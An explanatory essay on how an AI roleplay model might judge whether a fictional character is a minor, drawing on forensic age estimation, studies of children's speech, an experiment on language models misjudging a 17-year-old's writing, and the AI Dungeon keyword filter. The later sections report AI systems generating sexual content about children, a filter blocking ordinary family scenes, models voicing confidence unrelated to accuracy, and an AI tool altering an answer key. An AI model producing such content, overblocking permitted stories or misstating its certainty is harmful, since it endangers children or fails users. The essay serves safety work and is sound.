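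Characters can break laws, however, and people break some laws far more often than others. Drug War Facts quotes a report from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of American pupils, in which 59% of twelfth-graders and a quarter of eighth-graders had tried alcohol, and 29% of twelfth-graders had drunk some in the past 30 days. Healio's *Survey* (2023) notes that 62.6% of high-school seniors in the 2023 survey reported no alcohol, cannabis or nicotine use in the past 30 days, so more than a third had used at least one. Drinking a beer at a party is therefore weak evidence that a character is an adult. Buying one from a shop assistant who checks her licence is stronger evidence, unless the story hints that the licence is false.

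Being too young for something can set an upper limit on a character's age. If Bea complains that she is too young to vote in November's election, she will still be under 18 on election day, so she is a minor now. If a waiter correctly refuses to sell her wine because of her age, she is under 21 but could be a minor or an adult. Driving usually suggests an older character, but it can suggest a younger one when the story treats it as an offence. A boy who takes his father's car and hides from the police because he is too young for a licence is probably under 16 or 17.

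## Descriptions of the body and of growing up

A school year gives a reader something to calculate with. A description of a character's body is less exact, but many character cards contain one even when they never mention school. These two passages are invented:

> Ines was short and slight, with a round face and freckles, and strangers tended to guess her age too low.

> Theo's voice had started to crack over the summer. The trousers his aunt bought in April now stopped above his ankles.

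Both descriptions make the character seem young, but Ines could be 15, 25 or 50, because the words about her describe a build she may keep all her life. Theo is almost certainly a boy in his early or middle teens, since he is described as growing in ways that will stop within a few years.

### Build and stages of growth

"Short", "slight" and "petite" compare a character's size with other people's, and "baby-faced" compares the face. Many adults fit each of these descriptions. People are poor at judging a child's age from a face alone, so a narrator's remark that someone "looks about sixteen" is only a rough guess. Age estimates made by software are also disputed. When the UK government proposed using AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces, a coalition of refugee and children's organisations argued that the result should never decide a case, according to EIN's *Report warns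 of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. A language model in a text roleplay has even less to go on, because it is given only the few adjectives the writer chose.

A description of a growth stage indicates a character's age because these stages happen at fairly well-known ages. Children lose their milk teeth between about 6 and 12, so a girl with a wobbly front tooth and a new one coming through is a young child. A boy's voice usually breaks in his early or middle teens. Outgrowing clothes every term fits a wider range of ages, since it can happen until growth ends, at about 14 or 15 for most girls and 16 or 17 for most boys, though some boys grow for longer.

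Some phrases imply growth without naming a stage. People don't usually call a man of 30 "tall for his age", because height hardly changes through most of adult life, so the phrase suggests that the character is still growing. "She'll grow into that coat" also suggests this. "She could pass for twelve" implies only that she is not 12, and she might be 15 or 25.

The model also has to check what caused the change. Adults lose teeth in accidents, their voices crack with grief, and they outgrow their trousers by putting on weight. Pregnancy can make a woman's feet larger. The phrase "milk tooth" rules out an adult's accident, and trousers that are now too short are better evidence of growth than trousers that are too tight. As with school, the change has to belong to the present scene, since "She lost her first tooth in this kitchen" could be a grandmother's memory.

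### What doctors can tell from a body

Doctors cannot determine a person's chronological age from their body. The best-known scale of bodily maturity, created by the British paediatrician James Tanner, divides puberty into five stages. Tanner objected to using the scale to estimate age. In the journal *Pediatrics* in 1998, he and A. L. Rosenbloom argued that the stages measure maturity and do not correspond to particular ages.

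Even assigning the pubertal stage is hard. *Skeletal Maturity Assessment in Pediatric ACL-Reconstruction*, a paper on knee surgery in young people, reports that surgeons identify it correctly less than 60% of the time and do worst at the middle stage. Experienced paediatric clinicians can be reliable when a child has clearly not begun puberty or has clearly finished it.

X-rays and scans are more objective. The Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee's *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age* (2023) reviewed them for the UK government, which has to decide the ages of young asylum seekers who have no documents. By the late teens, wisdom teeth are almost the only teeth still developing, and age estimates based on them have a standard deviation of about two years. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly a third of the estimates are off by more than two years.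 Estimates based on the hand and wrist have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2 years for males and between 0.3 and 1.4 years for females, depending on the study.

RCPCH, the professional body for UK paediatricians, responded that such methods give only a range of ages and are not precise enough. The committee agreed that no method can predict age precisely, so it recommended that assessors ask whether a person's claimed age is possible, rather than how old the person is.

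That question suits roleplay because there is often a stated age to check. If the character cards for Ines and Theo both say 24, nothing in Ines's description makes that unlikely, but Theo's description conflicts with it. An age of 24 is close to impossible for a character who is losing milk teeth, although an occasional adult keeps a single milk tooth into middle age.

### Signs of growth and signs of maturity

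In age assessment, signs that a body is still growing are usually better evidence of age than signs that it has stopped. *Forensic Age Estimation of the Knee with 3D MEDIC MRI* found that a knee which still showed signs of growth was very unlikely to belong to an adult. But about two in five of the females under 18 already had knees at the final stage, so a mature knee was poor evidence that a woman or girl was an adult.

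Fiction has the same imbalance. A boy with stubble and broad shoulders may be 16, and a girl may reach her full height before high school, so these descriptions are weak evidence that a character is an adult. But Theo's short trousers and cracking voice are good reasons to doubt that he is one.

A character's race may also affect how old a model judges them to be. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, cite research in which people tended to judge Black children to be older than White children. They then had people judge how old girls looked in pictures generated by four image models. The Black girls looked older than the White girls in pictures from two of the models, but not in those from the other two. A language model with the same bias would be more likely to mistake a tall Black fifteen-year-old for an adult. The pictures are only indirect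 evidence that this happens in text.

### Why 17 and 19 look alike

Most of the physical changes that a storyteller would mention are over by 17, and the first signs of ageing come much later. Even an X-ray shows little difference between a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old. The Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee cites a study in which 119 Zurich boys had their wrists X-rayed every birthday. Only 28% had fully mature wrists at 18, and 62% did at 19. Wisdom teeth vary even more. Across seven populations, the proportion of 18-year-old males with mature ones ranged from about 3% to 30%.

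These differences lead to many errors when someone has to classify a person as a minor or an adult. *Diagnostic performance of Demirjian's third molar maturation stages G, G1, and H* cites a study by Acharya in India that sorted people into the two groups by their wisdom teeth. It classified 85.7% of the minors and 60% of the adults correctly, so it put about one minor in seven with the adults and two adults in five with the minors. The people whom governments most need to assess also tend to be close to the boundary between the two groups. In Home Office figures that the UK committee quotes, 71% of unaccompanied young asylum seekers said they were 16 or 17.

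If a character is described only as "tall, with dark eyes and a trace of a moustache", a roleplay model can't estimate his age more accurately than a doctor could from an X-ray. If the character card gives his age as 19, the description neither supports nor contradicts it. If the card gives no age, a school year or a birthday is far more useful than his appearance.

Age is hard to judge medically at 18, but some descriptions of growth are still reliable. Milk teeth and a breaking voice suggest an age well below 18, so an error of a year or two rarely changes whether the character is under 18. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* does describe healthy adolescents who grow and reach puberty later than their classmates, and a late developer might still be outgrowing his clothes at 18. But a writer who wanted an 18-year-old with a newly breaking voice would probably mention that it was late.

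A fictional character's age may be easier to judge than a real person's in one respect, because writers often choose physical details to signal it. For example, a writer may mention a gap-toothed smile so that readers will recognise a seven-year-old. Other details are there for atmosphere or are borrowed from another character. The medical error margins therefore can't serve as error rates for fiction, but they do show that even a close examination of a real body would leave the age uncertain.

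### Several youthful descriptions together

Each word in Ines's description fits many adults, but fewer adults fit all of them, so several youthful descriptions together are stronger evidence than any one alone.

As an invented example, suppose writers describe 20% of adult characters as short, 20% as slight and 10% as baby-faced, and use each word for 50% of minors. If the three descriptions were independent within each group, all three would apply to 0.4% of adults and 12.5% of minors. The combination would then be about 31 times as common among minors, although no single word would be more than five times as common.

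Real descriptions overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Short people are often slight too, and a writer describing a small woman may mention her size in every paragraph. "Short", "tiny" and "barely five feet" together give little more information than any one of them alone. A model that counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would become more confident each time the writer repeated the same trait in different words.

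Different kinds of description are better evidence of a character's age than one kind repeated, and doctors combine methods of estimating age for the same reason. According to *Shoulder MRI for Forensic Age Estimation*, the usual protocol includes a physical examination and assessments of the hand and teeth, with the collarbone added once the hand has finished growing. The UK committee calls teeth and bones "semi-independent" because poverty and ill health seem to affect teeth less, so a child's teeth may be developing on schedule even when her bones are behind for her age.

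In a story, the most useful addition to a description of build is a detail about growth or how other people treat the character's body. Suppose Ines's card also said that her feet didn't reach the floor when she sat at the table, and that her mother was keeping a cousin's old coats until she was big enough for them. The detail about her feet adds little to "short", but the coats are much better evidence of her age because they show that her mother expects her to grow.

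Adult details, such as laughter lines or greying hair, would make it much easier to believe that Ines is 40 and simply has a round face. Writers describing a youthful-looking adult will probably include such a detail eventually, so a long physical description without one is weak evidence that the character is a minor.

### Adults who fit youthful descriptions

People with restricted growth (dwarfism) may be shorter as adults than most ten-year-olds. A hormone condition can leave a man of 30 without a beard. Some disabled adults need help to wash, dress or travel, which readers may associate with childhood. Many other adults look young and are repeatedly asked to prove their age in shops.

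Treating adults as children because of their bodies demeans them. If a model refuses to let a woman with restricted growth get married in a story, the refusal implies to a user with the same condition that something is improper about her own marriage. A rule that treated short characters as possible children would cause this harm repeatedly, and mostly to the same groups of people.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models tend to portray disabled people as lacking independence. In a roleplay, a model might give a disabled woman of 35 a mother who chooses her clothes, then treat this detail it had added itself as a sign that the woman is a child.

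In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how five open-weight models respond to disabled users by asking 500 questions with and without a mention of a disability. One model explained the Higgs boson with graduate-level mathematics, but switched to metaphors when the user was blind and used a screen reader, even though screen readers can handle properly formatted mathematics. On average, answers read almost one school grade simpler when a disability was mentioned. The study's main index combines losses of technical content with shifts towards a patronising tone. Most of its components count only these changes and not the reverse, so ordinary variation between two answers would also raise the index, which makes its exact value hard to interpret. But human raters also preferred the answers given without a disclosure. The study did not test whether models underestimate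 the ages of disabled characters.

Neither build nor dependence on others is good evidence of age by itself, so a model should not treat a stated adult age as doubtful because a character is 130 centimetres tall or has a carer. Writers sometimes describe a disabled man of 40 as having "the mind of a six-year-old", but this is a comparison of abilities, and he is still 40. A story may raise separate questions about what he can consent to.

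A description of a character's stage of growth narrows her age more than a description of her size does. "Ines is very small" can be true of a woman for 60 years, but "Ines is losing her milk teeth" can be true of her for only a few years of childhood. Reading the second sentence as evidence that Ines is a child does not insult small women, because it does not describe them. Restricted growth can explain a small body, but not a wobbly milk tooth or a coat that someone is saving for when she is bigger. This distinction is harder to apply to a character who has looked ten for three centuries, because she never grows.

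A few adults go through changes that resemble puberty. A trans man who begins taking testosterone at 30 may find that his voice breaks, and a late developer may have his growth spurt at 18. A model that inferred from either description alone that the character was a child would be wrong, though a line about the treatment or the delay would usually prevent the mistake.

The forensic paper *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals* notes that many countries assign people the lowest plausible age to avoid classing minors as adults, and that this overlooks the harm of classing adults as minors. A language model that doubted whether every short or baby-faced character was an adult would have the same fault, and would still gain almost no information about whether a full-grown character was 17 or 19.

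## Childlike speech, behaviour and writing style

Many character cards mention neither a school nor a body, but almost every roleplay contains dialogue, and writers often use it to signal a character's age. In this invented scene, a boy is visiting a museum with his uncle:

> "Is that a skellington?" said Otto. "Does it know it's dead? Now I'm the dinosaur and you have to dig me up." His uncle said they could play after lunch. "But the dinosaur's hungry now," said Otto.

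Most readers will take Otto for a child of about four to six, although the scene doesn't give his age or school year or describe him. Showing through speech alone that a character is 16 rather than 20 would be much harder, because people of those ages talk in much the same way.

### How writers make a character sound young

Child characters tend to speak in short sentences with few subordinate clauses. Sentence length alone is weak evidence, because adult characters also speak briefly, especially when busy. In the kitchen scene, Joan's "It's on the fridge" is as short as anything Petra says.

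A character's vocabulary is stronger evidence of age when it shows what the character doesn't know. Someone who calls a stethoscope "the listening thing" lacks a word that most adults have. Plain words are weaker evidence because most conversation between adults consists of them.

Mispronunciations such as "skellington" and slips such as "goed" or "mouses" suggest a younger child than the standard forms do. A child who says "goed" is applying the regular past tense to an irregular verb, which fluent adults rarely do. In a novel, such a slip is probably deliberate. In a roleplay, it may be accidental because users type quickly. A misspelling that appears once in the narration and never in the character's dialogue is probably a typing error.

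The content of a character's questions is a better sign of age than their number, because fictional detectives ask many questions too, just as children do. Otto asks whether a skeleton knows it is dead, which suggests he doesn't yet understand death.

Behaviour such as play and dependence on adults needs to be judged as carefully as speech. Adults play cards and football, and Otto's uncle may well agree to dig up the dinosaur. The stronger signs that Otto is a child are that he starts a game of pretend without warning, expects a grown man to join in at once, and has to wait because his uncle decides when they eat. An adult might do any of this as a joke, but nobody in the museum reacts as if Otto is joking.

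### What the Antwerp project found

Researchers at the University of Antwerp examined such conventions in the project Constructing Age for Young Readers. They collected 738 prose texts by 27 British, Dutch and Flemish authors, published between 1970 and 2020, and annotated 242 of them for characters' ages (Geybels, 2023, *Reading the Reader from a Distance*). The annotators, many of them students, marked who spoke each line and whom each name or pronoun referred to. A character who appeared both as a child and as an adult had a separate entry for each age. Software could then collect, for example, everything that adolescents say.

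The books often gave no age, so the annotators inferred one from the context. They counted parents as adults, grandparents as old adults and secondary-school pupils as adolescents. Some of the results are therefore circular. If an annotator classed a woman as an adult because she has a son, the finding that adult characters have sons follows from the labelling.

The CAFYR project's online tool, *Age-associated traits*, lets anyone look up the adjectives, possessions and verbs that go with characters of each age in the project's annotated books. *Age in David Almond's Oeuvre* (Joosen, Anjirbag and colleagues, 2024) compares all four age groups in detail, but covers only 21 of those books, all by Almond, an English novelist who writes for children, teenagers and adults. The words below are examples of those that stood out in at least some of his novels.

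| Characters | Words in their speech | Verbs | Possessions | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (3–11) | miss, mr | giggle, whisper, ask, run, draw | parents, friends, bed | delicate, scrawny, clever, brave |
| Adolescents (12–19) | knife, killed, hate | shrug, mutter, gasp, run, paint | room, knife | strange, weird, different, dreamy |
| Adults (20–59) | son, work, pay | laugh, smile, lean, open | son, baby, office | sensible, reckless, burly |
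| Old adults (60 and over) | god, pray, sea, trees | sit, stand, lean, sigh | garden, beard, bed | sweet, nice, filthy |

Some of these patterns would mislead a reader who applied them to a single character. Almond's adults say "school" more often than his younger characters do, perhaps because parents and teachers have reasons to discuss it. The word "work" is associated with child and adolescent characters, but it may mean schoolwork. Children's and adolescents' leisure activities differ mainly in that children draw and adolescents paint. The three adjectives for old adults in the table are very weak evidence, since each occurs only twice.

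The age bands also limit what the comparison can show about minors, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old both count as "adolescents".

In *Constructing Age in Children's Literature*, Haverals and Joosen (2021) compared how characters of different ages speak in the 32 books of the Dutch author Guus Kuijer. Characters of all ages quarrel, but the children and adolescents use more intensifiers, such as "hartstikke" ("totally"), and flat denials, such as "nietes" ("no way"). The adults use more reasoning words, such as "bovendien" ("moreover"). Children account for most uses of the Dutch word for "childish", so a character who calls someone else childish is not necessarily older.

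The style of the narration is separate from the way a character talks, and it depends more on who the book is for. Young adult fiction is closer in style to adult fiction than to children's books, according to *Constructing Age for Young Readers*, a European Commission project summary on CORDIS. But the link between style and audience is loose. Geybels recounts how the Flemish author Aline Sax wrote a book for adults with reading difficulties, which a publisher then issued for children aged ten and over. Very simple prose in a character card is likewise weak evidence about the character, because it may reflect the writer's habits or intended readers.

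### Classifying speakers by their words

Before current language models, researchers trained small programs to guess a speaker's age from features they could count. Bullard and Alm did this in *Computational analysis to explore authors' depiction of characters* (2014) for 158 characters in English translations of 23 plays by August Strindberg and Henrik Ibsen. They pooled each character's lines and measured features such as line length, pronouns, verb forms and words for relatives. Their program used these features to label the character "young" or "old".

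The program was right for 74% of the characters in each author's plays. Most of the characters were old, so a program that always answered "old" would have scored 71% for Strindberg and 66% for Ibsen. When Bullard and Alm trained the program on one author and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 70% in both directions. For Strindberg's characters, that was slightly worse than always answering "old".

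Frequent use of family words suggested a young character in both authors' plays. Part of that result may come from the labels, because characters with children counted as old and those children counted as young. A character whose father is in the play has an obvious reason to say "father". Characters labelled young could also be adults, such as the heroine of Strindberg's *Miss Julie*, who is 25.

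Later work on real speakers did somewhat better. Jansen, Sinclair and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Age-Related Linguistic Patterns in Dialogue*, trained programs to distinguish speakers aged 19 to 29 from speakers aged 50 and over in transcribed conversations. The best program was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Short remarks were the hardest to classify. The remarks that the two best programs both got wrong averaged about six words, while the ones they both got right averaged nearly 14. People of any age say "yeah", so a single brief line in a roleplay will seldom show how old the speaker is.

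The words most typical of the younger group included "cool", "like", "cute" and "wanna". Everyone in that group was an adult. A character who talks this way may be younger than 50, but the slang isn't evidence that she is under 18.

Jansen and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Schler and others of blogs whose writers did include minors. Its program sorted bloggers into groups aged 13 to 17, 23 to 27, and 33 or over, and was right 76% of the time. Always choosing the largest group would have been right about 44% of the time. The result suggests that teenagers' writing style differs from that of people some years older. Because the groups left out everyone from 18 to 22, it doesn't show whether a program could tell a 17-year-old's blog from a 19-year-old's.

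### Three answers to an exam question

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested whether six models could match three handwritten answers to their writers. The answers were to an extra-credit question in a biology exam at an American community college: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within, and listed things she was glad to have, including a car and a phone. The 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for ice hockey. The 17-year-old boy wrote that happiness has numerous interpretations, and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy.

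Brianne Lee, an independent researcher, used these answers because the youngest writer, a boy, gave the most formal one, which reverses the usual expectation. In the "blind" trials, a model received only the answers and three labels, each giving an age and a sex, and had to use each label once. Random guessing would assign the boy's answer to an adult in two trials out of three.

| Model | Boy's answer assigned to an adult, blind trials | Average stated confidence, all answers, blind trials | Open-ended estimates of the boy's age counted as correct |
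|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 81% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 88% | 0% |

In the open-ended trials, Lee removed the labels and asked for an age, which is closer to a roleplay in which nobody has stated a character's age. Matching is easier because a model can rule out the other two writers. Every model did badly in the open-ended trials, even though an estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17. A model could answer "20" and receive credit for calling a minor an adult.

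The models' stated confidence was mostly uninformative. Across the matching trials, only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. The other two models showed no detectable relationship. A service that sent only its model's least confident age estimates to a human reviewer could therefore miss many mistakes. Lee also asked the models to divide 100% among the three writers. On average they gave the true writer between 25% and 61%, and the weaker models did poorly on this measure too.

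Information about the setting could make the model less accurate. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of all the answers correctly in the blind trials, but only 69% when told that they came from a community-college biology final. Describing them as responses to "a written survey" made no difference. Lee suggests, but did not test, that the model treated a description of the place as information about the people there. If so, a roleplay set in a college or an office might lead a model to overestimate the age of a 16-year-old visitor.

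Reminding the models, in one added sentence, that writers adapt their style to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. After most matching trials, Lee revealed the true ages and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 had been the least accurate model in the blind trials, yet it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, more than any other model.

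The study shows that the error can be severe, but not how common it is. Lee used three English texts on one topic, which she selected because they were misleading. Human readers might have made the same mistakes, but none were tested. The signed originals are lost, so nobody can check the recorded ages against them. Lee worked alone with AI tools that at one point altered the answer key. She reports catching this error before publication and has released the data for others to check.

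The writers were also real people answering an exam question. Fictional teenagers should be easier to identify, because a novelist who creates a 17-year-old usually wants readers to recognise a teenager and includes some signs of it. In a roleplay, though, the model may write the teenager's lines itself, and its usual polished prose can make the character sound older than anyone intended.

### What a childlike or mature style can show

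Signs of early childhood are informative because few adults show several of them at once. A character who says "skellington", wonders whether the dead know they are dead and asks for help with his shoes is very likely to be a small child. An error of a year or two in estimating his age hardly matters.

A mature style is weak evidence of adulthood, because many people can write and speak formally by their mid-teens when the occasion calls for it. "I take your point, but the figures for March don't support it" could come from a 50-year-old accountant or a 16-year-old in a debating final. If a character card says the speaker is 16, the sentence is no reason to doubt it. If the card calls her an adult but the story gives her a locker and a form tutor, her eloquence does little to resolve the conflict.

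Language models imitate children's language with varying success. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compared German children's descriptions of picture stories with models' imitations. The imitations were longer, had a less varied vocabulary and contained too few nouns. Showing the models examples helped only a little. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) reports better results for simulated child users, whose speech did not differ significantly from recorded children's speech on standard measures, though the paper claims only that the speech was plausible, not that it reproduced real children's speech. If the model wrote Otto's lines, their exact length or vocabulary is poor evidence of whether he is five or eight.

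### Adults who speak simply

Adults have many reasons to speak like children. There is little direct research on how models judge the ages of characters who speak this way, but the difference between how people speak and what they speak about offers some guidance.

A woman with a learning disability may use short sentences and familiar words, and want someone with her when she makes a difficult decision. If she talks about her 20 years at the garden centre and the flat she shares with a friend, her speech is consistent with a stated age of 41. Treating her as a child because of her sentence structure would be wrong and insulting.

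Someone learning English may make some of the same mistakes as a small child. "Yesterday I goed to bank for ask about mortgage" has grammar like a five-year-old's, but the topic suggests an adult. A child learning English would probably talk about different things. Sometimes the user is writing in a second language, and every character, including a grandmother, speaks in the same simple sentences. In that case the style reflects the user's English and isn't evidence of anyone's age.

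Comic and regional voices also cause errors in programs that count words. In J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books, the half-giant Hagrid says "fer", "yer" and "outta". When Geybels compared the speech of adults and children in the series, her software wrongly picked out these words as highly characteristic of adults, because one talkative adult used them so often. A program trained on a book with a lisping child could wrongly treat every lisp as a sign of childhood.

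Unusual spelling can also represent a lack of schooling. The narrator of Almond's *The True Tale of the Monster Billy Dean* writes "isolayshon" and "enjins" because he grew up shut away from other people and had very little education. Joosen and colleagues left the novel out of their comparison for this reason. A reader who saw only those two words might think the writer was six, but Billy could write them at any age if no one had taught him to spell.

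In all these cases, it helps to ask whether the character's way of speaking has an explanation other than age, and whether the character speaks that way to everyone. A goblin who says "me want shiny" in every scene has a comic voice. Adult partners sometimes use baby talk with each other but speak normally to everyone else. Otto would sound like a small child to his uncle, the museum guard and a stranger on the bus.

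## Family words, pet names and adult language that sounds young

Otto came to the museum with his uncle, but having an uncle doesn't make anyone a child, since plenty of people in their fifties still have one. Family words appear in almost every story, and they can make a character seem young because children spend so much of their time with relatives. Adults also use the vocabulary of childhood with each other, as in this invented scene:

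> "Lift your end, kiddo," said Nell's father, and they got the sofa as far as the landing. Nell had signed the lease that morning, and her little sister was already asking when she could visit. "Baby, where's the kettle?" Sam called from the kitchen.

"Kiddo", "little sister" and "baby" sound young, but none of them gives an age. The character Nell is very likely an adult, because she has signed a lease and has her own furniture to move, while her little sister could be 9 or 29.

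### What family words establish

A daughter can be any age, so the word "daughter" indicates a character's age only when the story also gives the parent's age. Nearly all mothers give birth between about 15 and 45, so the daughter of a 70-year-old woman is almost certainly an adult, and the daughter of a 30-year-old is almost certainly a minor. If the mother is 45, the daughter could be anything from a newborn to a woman of 30. Men can become fathers much later, so an elderly father is weaker evidence that his daughter is an adult. This calculation doesn't work for stepfamilies, because a stepmother may be younger than her stepdaughter.

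"Little sister" only means that a character is younger than her sibling. A 16-year-old's little sister is therefore a minor, but a 50-year-old's is probably in her forties. "Niece" and "cousin" narrow the age even less, because in some large families an aunt is younger than her niece. "The baby of the family" is the youngest sibling, who can be any age.

A character called a "mother", "husband" or "widow" is probably an adult, though a few mothers are 16 and some places allow marriage before 18. A character called a "grandfather" is almost certainly an adult.

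The way a writer uses a family word can give slight evidence of a character's age. If the narrator introduces a character only as "the baker's daughter", she is probably young, because a woman of 50 would more often have her own trade or household in the story. But "young" in such stories can include people well into their twenties, so the phrase does little to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

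Words about care and legal responsibility are usually better evidence of age than words about kinship, because they imply that someone else makes decisions for the character. For most people, that arrangement ends at about 18.

| Detail in the story | What it suggests about the character | Who else it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| She has a legal guardian | Probably a minor | An adult who, in a court's view, cannot manage her own affairs |
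| A babysitter looks after him | Almost certainly a young child | A grown man, if his friends are joking |
| She works as a babysitter | Very little | Teenagers and adults of any age |
| A parent signs her permission slip for a school trip | Very probably a minor | An 18-year-old whose school still asks parents to sign |
| Her parents are in court over who she will live with | Very probably a minor | Rarely, a disabled adult who needs care |
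| She is someone's foster daughter | Probably a minor | A grown woman who kept the name for the relationship |
| Her mother is her emergency contact | Very little | Anyone with a job or a gym membership |

In the rows on babysitting, the job is strong evidence of the child's age but almost none of the sitter's, who may be 14 herself. The rows on the permission slip and the emergency contact both involve a form with a mother's name, but the mother uses the permission slip to give consent on her daughter's behalf, while an employer uses the emergency contact form only to know whom to call.

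### Pet names, baby talk and party clothes

Nell's father has presumably called her "kiddo" since she was small and kept using the name after she grew up. A nickname from a parent often dates from childhood, so it shows little about a character's current age. "Princess", "champ" and "little one" can last just as long.

Adult partners often call each other "baby", so a model that took the word as a sign of childhood would misjudge many couples. The word isn't evidence of adulthood either, because a fifteen-year-old may say it to his first girlfriend. A romance between two characters also doesn't show that they are adults. The romance is often the reason their ages matter, so inferring adulthood from it would be circular.

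English speakers often call grown women "girls". "The girls from accounts" are colleagues, a "girls' weekend" may be for pensioners, and "girl, listen" often begins a conversation between friends. The speaker's age matters too, since a woman of 80 might describe her 45-year-old doctor as "that nice girl". Similarly, a detective near retirement may call a 24-year-old recruit "kid" throughout a novel, meaning only that the recruit is new to the job.

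Words like "girl" are stronger evidence of age in plain narration than in dialogue. A character may call a grown woman a girl out of friendship or long habit, but a narrator who isn't part of the story has neither reason. If that narrator writes "A girl was waiting by the gate", she is more likely to be a child or a teenager than a woman of 40, though she might still be 20.

Names for parents can also make an adult speaker sound like a child. A ship's crew may call the cook "Mum" because she makes them eat vegetables, and a husband may call his wife "Mother" years after their children have left home. In some languages, people also address strangers with family words, which makes this mistake easier.

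Baby talk is usually evidence about the listener, because the people who say things like "Who's a hungry boy, then?" are mostly adults talking to babies, pets and sometimes each other. If Sam and Nell have just carried a sofa upstairs and Sam says this while Nell looks for the biscuits, it is a private joke between two adults. A model that counted the line as childlike speech by Sam would misread both characters.

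Clothes can also suggest childhood without being evidence of it. If Nell wears a striped tie and a cardboard prefect's badge to a school-themed quiz night at her office, the costume isn't evidence that she is a child, just as a doctor's coat at Halloween isn't evidence that a seven-year-old is an adult. But if she wore the same tie every morning and then caught the school bus, it would be part of a uniform and good evidence that she was a pupil.

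### Telling a form of address from a fact

Most of these cases can be resolved by asking whether the word is a form of address or states a fact about the character, and whether the surrounding facts fit an adult life.

Grammar usually shows whether a word is a form of address or part of a claim about age. In "Lift your end, kiddo", removing the last word wouldn't change what Nell's father wants her to do, whereas "Nell is a child" makes a claim that is true or false in the story. But some sentences that look like claims about age are exaggerations, as when a sergeant says of a 23-year-old soldier, "She's just a kid." Idioms such as "the baby of the family" can mislead in the same way. Grammar therefore helps most when the word is plainly a form of address, and a sentence that looks like a statement of fact still needs checking against the rest of the story.

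The most useful surrounding facts are ones the writer had another reason to include. Nell's lease is there because the scene is about moving house. A divorce, a pension, ten years with one employer or a visit from a grown-up son would be just as useful. The character's stated age shouldn't count among these facts, because it is the claim the model is checking.

Changing the facts around a pet name can reverse the conclusion:

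> "Lift your end, kiddo," said Nell's father, and they got the science project into the boot. He had again forgotten to sign the museum form.

"Kiddo" is still a form of address and shows almost nothing about Nell's age. Here the science project and the unsigned form suggest that she is a schoolchild. The model would have misread the sofa scene if it had taken "kiddo" as proof of childhood, and it would misread this one if it had learned from the sofa scene to take the word as a sign of an adult.

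An innocent explanation for one word doesn't explain other signs that a character is young. If Sam habitually calls Nell "baby", a model still has to consider separately any mention of a form tutor, a bedtime or a mother who has to approve her plans for Saturday. The number of people who use a word is also a clue. If only Sam calls her "little one", it is probably a pet name, but if the postman, the librarian and a passing stranger all do, they may be describing what they see.

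### The AI Dungeon filter

A filter that only searches for words can't address either question. The best-known example in text roleplay comes from *AI Dungeon*, an online game that the Utah company Latitude launched in December 2019. Players typed what their character did or said, and software from OpenAI continued the story (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). In spring 2021, OpenAI found through monitoring that some players' inputs were leading the game to produce sexual content about children, and told Latitude to act immediately.

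Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April 2021, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Some players soon complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, according to the copy of Simonite's report in the AI Incident Database. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player recalled playing a mother who hugged her children goodbye as she left for work. The filter blocked the scene and would not let the game mention the children. It also stopped a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word. Latitude's Nick Walton told Vice that these flags were errors.

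In the laptop case, the filter seems to have found a child's age without checking what it described. The mother's children probably were young, so the filter may have been right about their ages but wrong to flag a hug at the front door. Neither case is strictly a false alarm, because the filter didn't mistake an adult character for a minor. But a filter that flags a family scene because of the word "kids" could just as easily flag a scene in which a detective calls a recruit "kid".

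In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude later blamed its filter's problems on haste. It said it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have barred subjects common in adventure games, such as fantasy violence. Latitude called its filter simple and "poorly executed", and said that even players who understood OpenAI's policy had trouble writing stories because of false positives.

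Players also lost some privacy because of the errors. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021), which describes the filter as a blocklist, reports that many players were angry to learn that Latitude was searching their private stories for keywords and that moderators were reading them. Latitude adjusted the filter and announced a new approach in August 2021. According to Techdirt, this dealt with the excessive blocking and let the company keep its access to OpenAI's technology.

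The evidence is mainly complaints, screenshots and the company's own admission. None of it includes an error rate, and Latitude did not explain in these accounts how the filter worked. The evidence is also five years old, and a current language model would have little trouble distinguishing a laptop from a child. The episode is better evidence about word lists than about the models that have replaced them, although a service may still run a word list alongside a model because it is fast and cheap.

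### xAI's instruction on "teenage" and "girl"

Critics have accused xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, of telling its model to give single words too little weight, whereas Latitude's filter gave them too much. xAI publishes some of Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* (January 2026), Belanger quoted a line from these instructions saying that the words "teenage" or "girl" do "not necessarily imply underage". FindLaw, describing a lawsuit that quotes from the instructions, says xAI published them in November 2025.

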